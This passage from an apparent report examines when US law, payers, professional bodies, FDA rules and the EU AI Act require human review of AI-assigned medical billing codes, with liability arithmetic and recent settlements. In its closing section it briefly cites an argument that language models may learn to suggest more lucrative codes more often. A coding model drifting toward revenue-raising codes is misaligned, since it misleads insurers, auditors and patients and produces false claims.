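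None of the three coding trials compared these designs with ordinary assisted review. An office could make the comparison by randomly assigning withheld records to blind or assisted coding, then having a panel code the same records without seeing either result. The office would learn how often coders accept wrong suggestions and whether hiding the suggestions makes them miss more codes.

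## When the law or professional rules require a person to review

No US federal law requires a person to check every medical code before a hospital bills for it. Hospitals still have strong legal reasons to review some codes, and for a few other uses of clinical AI the law does insist on a human decision. A requirement for review can arise in four ways:

- A statute or regulation reserves a decision for a person or requires human oversight.
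- Liability makes it risky to use unreviewed output, although no rule forbids it.
- A professional code or a payer's terms call for review.
- Regulators allow the software only for uses in which a person can check it or take over.

The official ICD-10-CM guidelines, which federal regulations make binding, come closest to setting a general duty of review in US coding. They state that "the entire record should be reviewed" to find the reason for the visit and the conditions treated. They do not specify that a person must do this, but software that reads only the discharge summary would seem to fall short of them, even if a coder later approves its codes.

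### What "knowingly" means in the False Claims Act

Most of the legal risk comes from the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable to the government. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf. They filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, according to a June 2026 note by the law firm McGuireWoods.

The act, in the U.S. Code's *False claims*, defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether the information is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The false information must also be "material", meaning it could naturally influence the payment. A wrong code that could not affect what Medicare pays would normally fall outside the act.

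In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the test is what the defendant actually believed when it submitted the claim. A hospital that suspected its codes were wrong can't defend itself with a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers thought of later.

The penalty is three times the government's loss plus $5,000 to $10,000 per claim. Inflation adjustments had raised the per-claim minimum above $14,000 by 2025. Suppose software adds a wrong code to 1,000 Medicare claims and each is overpaid by $200. The hospital owes $200,000 if the error was innocent, but if it knowingly submitted false claims, it could owe $600,000 in damages and more than $14 million in penalties. A court can reduce the damages to double the loss if the hospital cooperates fully and reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, before any legal action begins and before it knows of any investigation.

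### Three autocoding errors under the act

Suppose first that the software codes one patient's past breast cancer as active, although it usually gets such cases right. In a 1999 ruling excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, a federal appeals court held that negligence and innocent mistakes do not violate the act. The hospital would still have to return any overpayment once it found out.

Suppose that an audit in March finds that the software codes most past breast cancers as active, and the hospital keeps using the software until the fall to avoid a backlog. From March on, the hospital knows that many of these codes are false. Of the three cases, this is the clearest one for liability, and the audit report would be the main evidence.

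In the third, harder case, a hospital lowers its threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 to clear a backlog and bills the additional codes without review. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented records, this adds 100 codes, of which 35 are wrong. McGuireWoods notes that coding systems commonly log confidence scores and overrides, and that staff can change thresholds or bypass review queues to work faster. Such logs could be strong evidence of reckless disregard. The government would still have to prove that particular codes were false and material, which a low score alone does not establish. But a hospital whose own tests found a third of these codes wrong would struggle to argue that it believed they were correct. Deleting the scores or never testing them would not reliably protect the hospital, since the act also covers deliberate ignorance.

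Any threshold lets some wrong codes through, and a hospital that audits its software knows roughly how many. Using the software with that knowledge is probably not reckless in itself. Human coders also make errors at a known rate, and McGuireWoods notes that the act does not impose strict liability for every inaccurate claim produced with AI. A hospital would be in a better position if it had documented why it chose the threshold and corrected the errors it found.

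The legal treatment of unreviewed codes can matter more for the threshold than the overpayment itself. Suppose courts considered every wrong code that nobody had reviewed reckless, but forgave a coder's mistakes. With a $200 overpayment and the lowest penalty before inflation, an unreviewed error would cost 3 × $200 + $5,000 = $5,600. A review would still cost $11 on average. The software should then code an item only if:

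(1 − p) × $5,600 < $11, so p > 0.998

The threshold without this penalty was 0.945. Few wrong codes lead to a lawsuit. If one in 50 did, the average cost of an unreviewed error would be about $308 and the threshold would be about 0.964.

### The duty to return overpayments

A hospital can also break the law by keeping money it received innocently. Federal law requires Medicare providers to report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it. Since 2025, Medicare's rules have used the False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly" to decide when a provider has identified an overpayment. They also allow up to 180 days for a good-faith investigation of related overpayments. Under the U.S. Code, keeping an overpayment creates an "obligation" that nobody may knowingly avoid, so keeping the money can itself lead to triple damages.

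An audit of automatic codes can therefore create work well beyond its sample. If three of 100 codes are wrong because the software misreads a note template, the hospital has reason to search for every other bill based on that template. This is another reason to keep the scores and software version behind each code, since they make the affected bills easier to find.

Several recent settlements concerned errors that organizations had apparently found and left uncorrected. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a $32 million settlement paid by an operator of psychiatric hospitals and its executives over payments that the operator's own consultants had identified as overpayments. A national insurer paid $117.7 million to settle allegations that it searched medical records for diagnoses to add but did not withdraw codes that the same search showed to be unsupported.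 The insurer also allegedly submitted or failed to delete codes for morbid obesity in patients whose recorded body-mass index did not fit the diagnosis, a mismatch that a simple program could have flagged.

Two more settlements followed in October. *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations* (Gleeson, 2026) reports a settlement over allegations that the company failed to withdraw inaccurate codes. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026) announces a smaller one over allegations of submitting or failing to delete invalid codes. The settlements do not establish that the allegations were true, but they indicate that software that only looks for missing diagnoses puts its owner at legal risk, especially if its output also shows which existing codes lack support.

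A provider that reports its own false diagnosis codes can still face a large settlement. The Villages Health System in Florida disclosed such codes and agreed to a settlement of more than $541.5 million, according to Law360's *Bankrupt Villages Health System Agrees To $541.5M FCA Deal*.

### Has autonomous coding led to an enforcement case?

No published enforcement case appears to have depended on whether an AI system assigned codes without review or on which confidence threshold it used.

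In the nearest precedent, University of Colorado Health paid $23 million in 2024 to settle government allegations about its billing for emergency visits. Its hospitals allegedly billed the highest level of visit automatically if staff had checked a patient's vital signs more than once an hour on average, however ill the patient was. Ruttinger (2025), in *Avoiding False Claims Act Landmines in AI-Assisted Coding and Medical Billing*, cites the settlement as a warning about algorithms that apply one rule to thousands of patients. A confidence threshold would not have helped, because the software applied a fixed rule exactly as written.

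Other cases involved software in different roles. Norwood's *Bombshell ACO Whistleblower Lawsuit Highlights Needs for Accuracy, Not Maximization* describes a suit accusing doctors of knowingly using software from Aledade, a company that works with medical practices, to trigger improper billing. When Norwood wrote, the case was still open and none of the doctors had filed an answer. Troy Health, a private Medicare insurer, used AI to enroll people without their consent. Medical Economics (2026) calls the insurer's agreement with prosecutors the first of its kind for health care fraud carried out with AI, but the case did not involve coding.

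Software vendors can also face legal claims. Graves, in *Navigating the False Claims Act in the Age of AI*, describes a $145 million settlement with an electronic records vendor that took payments from drug companies to have its software suggest certain drugs to doctors. But hospitals can't count on vendors to share the cost of coding errors, because many contracts make the customer solely responsible for compliance. McGuireWoods warns that the government could use such a clause as evidence that the hospital knew the software had limits.

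### Audits of private Medicare plans

Medicare Advantage plans are private Medicare plans that receive more money for sicker members. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, does not validate the plans' diagnoses before paying. For fiscal year 2025, CMS estimated improper payments of $23.7 billion, or 6.1 percent of spending, according to GAO's *Program Integrity* (2026).

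Contractors produce this estimate by reading the medical records of a sample of members. They first check that each record is valid, with a signature, a date and a suitable type of provider, and then whether it supports the diagnosis. One error they look for is a diagnosis of a condition the patient no longer has, like the breast cancer in the first example. If the first reviewer finds a diagnosis unsupported, a second reviewer must confirm that finding. A reviewer who is unsure can abstain by passing the case to a panel, which makes the final decision. As GAO describes it, however, the second review covers only rejected diagnoses, so a diagnosis that the first reviewer wrongly accepts would not get a second review.

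CMS also runs separate audits to recover money from individual insurers. It samples 35 to 200 members per contract, and one valid medical record is enough to support each group of diagnoses that raised a payment. CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* (2026) confirms that certified coders review these records. CMS also plans to give its coders an AI tool, but *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026) states that human certified coders will make every coding decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment. This commitment is CMS policy, not a statute, and software could still decide the cases in which the insurer keeps its money.

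How much an insurer could have to repay depends heavily on whether CMS may extrapolate from its sample. Suppose CMS finds an average overpayment of $500 among 200 sampled members of a plan with 40,000. The insurer repays $100,000 without extrapolation, or $20 million with simple extrapolation. A 2023 rule expressly provided for extrapolation from payment year 2018 onward, but a federal court in Texas vacated it because the government had not followed the required notice-and-comment procedure, as Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025) explains. The government appealed in November 2025, and Ferraina wrote in January that the government would obey the ruling while it stood.

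The audits are also slow. CMS last recovered a significant amount for payment year 2007, and it does not plan to start the audits for 2022 until January 2027. An insurer may therefore run faulty software for years before an auditor sees the results. The health department's inspector general also audits plans. Two of its reports in September 2026 found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at plans run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026).

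### Diagnoses without a visit

In April 2026, CMS made it less profitable to search old records for diagnoses. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* explains that insurers use such searches to add diagnoses that doctors did not submit. Some of these diagnoses are "unlinked", meaning the insurer does not tie them to a particular visit. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) excludes unlinked diagnoses from 2027 payment calculations, except for members who switch insurers. It also excludes diagnoses from audio-only appointments.

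CMS expects the change in diagnosis sources to lower payments by 1.53 percent on average. In the same announcement, CMS equates an overall increase of 2.48 percent with just over $13 billion, so the reduction is worth about $8 billion. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the unlinked diagnoses, since the effect of excluding audio-only appointments rounds to zero.

Under the rule, even a correct diagnosis counts only if the insurer can link it to a visit, however confident the software is. The rule doesn't require anyone to review the code, so a wrong diagnosis with a link still counts if nobody audits it. But the link gives an auditor a specific note to check.

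### What professional bodies expect of coders

The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA) is a professional body that certifies coders. Under its Standards of Ethical Coding, revised in 2016, coders should report only codes that the record clearly supports, query the doctor when the record is unclear, and not help develop coding technology that breaks the official requirements. AAPC, another large certifying body, has a code of ethics based on broader principles such as integrity and competence. Neither document requires a person to check every code that software assigns.

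These codes apply to members and don't cover software. A certified coder who approves suggestions without reading the record may breach them, but if a hospital removes the coder, that breach can't occur. Coders who configure or audit an autonomous system are still subject to the codes.

In its 2025 guidance on AI tools that draft clinical notes, NHS England expects clinicians to check the output. For coding, it has required hospital trusts to audit a sample of records every year, with a minimum accuracy of 90 percent for primary diagnoses and 80 percent for secondary ones. These audits can cover automatic codes as easily as human ones, and they don't require anyone to read every record.

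### When clinical software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes administrative software, such as software that processes claims and billing information, so coding software used only for billing normally needs no FDA authorization. If a hospital used the same software to decide who should get treatment, the developer could no longer rely on that exclusion.

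The law also excludes some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The law does not require her to do this review. FDA guidance recommends that such software disclose missing or unexpected patient data, which is one way to state uncertainty, but the software does not have to include a confidence score.

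Some devices make a diagnosis without a clinician. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. A trained operator photographs the retina, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software returns "insufficient quality" instead of a diagnosis. The operator then retakes them, dilating the pupils if necessary, and refers the patient if that fails.

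In the trial behind the authorization, the device could give a result for 96 percent of patients. Among those, it detected 87 percent of cases with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the other patients. It withholds a result when the photograph is poor, but still gives a definite answer for a borderline case if the photograph is sharp. Coding software could use a similar check for empty notes, which caused many of the errors in the medium-confidence group in Liège.

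### Insurance denials and the EU's AI Act

Some states reserve certain insurance decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such a denial, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

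All three laws apply only to decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still approve care automatically. The same reasoning could justify limiting human review to codes that raise a bill. The laws probably do not cover an insurer's software that rejects a hospital's code and lowers the payment, because that dispute is about coding, not whether the patient needed care.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias". Article 14 does not require a person to check each output, except for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where at least two people must verify a match.

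As adopted in 2024, the act's requirements for high-risk systems were to cover a list of sensitive uses starting in August 2026 and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, starting in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, AI in medical devices does not have to comply yet. Assigning billing codes is not on the list of sensitive uses, so Article 14 would probably affect coding software only if it counted as a medical device.

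Few of these rules mention uncertainty, and none sets a confidence threshold.

| Rule | Source of the requirement | What a person must check | Mention of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10-CM guidelines | Regulation | Whole record, but reviewer not specified | The doctor's uncertainty, not the software's |
| False Claims Act and duty to return overpayments | Liability | Nothing specific | None |
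| Recovery audits of private Medicare plans | Payer's terms | Decisions that could lead to repayment | None in the policy on AI |
| CMS estimate of improper payments | Payer's terms | Sampled records, with a second check of rejected diagnoses | Unsure reviewers can pass a case to a panel |
| 2027 rule on unlinked diagnoses | Payer's terms | Nothing; most diagnoses need a link to a visit | None |
| AHIMA standards | Professional code | Nothing specific to software | Coders query unclear records |
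| Exclusion for decision support (FDA) | Permitted use | Nothing, but the clinician must be able to check the basis | Guidance recommends disclosing missing data |
| LumineticsCore | Permitted use | Patients for whom the device gives no result or finds disease | "Insufficient quality" |
| State laws on insurance denials | Statute | Denials on grounds of medical necessity | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Statute | Oversight of the system, not each output | Limitations and automation bias |

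### Should a person have to check every code?

Graves argues that autonomous coding still needs human verification and auditing, even if it is more accurate overall. Language models may learn that certain codes bring in more money and suggest them more often, and staff who rely on the software may lose the skill to notice this. A legal duty to review has an advantage over a hospital's own threshold, because the hospital may ignore harm to insurers, patients and researchers. It would also require someone to check the high-confidence errors that a threshold lets through.

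Reading every record is expensive, though. In the earlier table with $200 errors, reviewing all 1,000 records cost $11,000, compared with $6,000 for a threshold of 0.95. With a fixed staff, requiring review of every record could also make the codes worse. A department with 2,000 minutes for those records could spend two minutes on each of them, or five minutes on each of the 400 that the software withholds. GAO reports that CMS officials also consider medical reviews costly and time-intensive, and that checking diagnoses before payment could require significant resources because the program has 35 million members.

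Required reviews can also become a formality, with reviewers approving the computer's output without examining it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A signature given that quickly satisfies a rule that requires only human approval, and it may persuade patients and auditors that somebody read the record. Because people often accept wrong suggestions, a law that required review without setting a standard for it could leave many errors in place and make them look verified.
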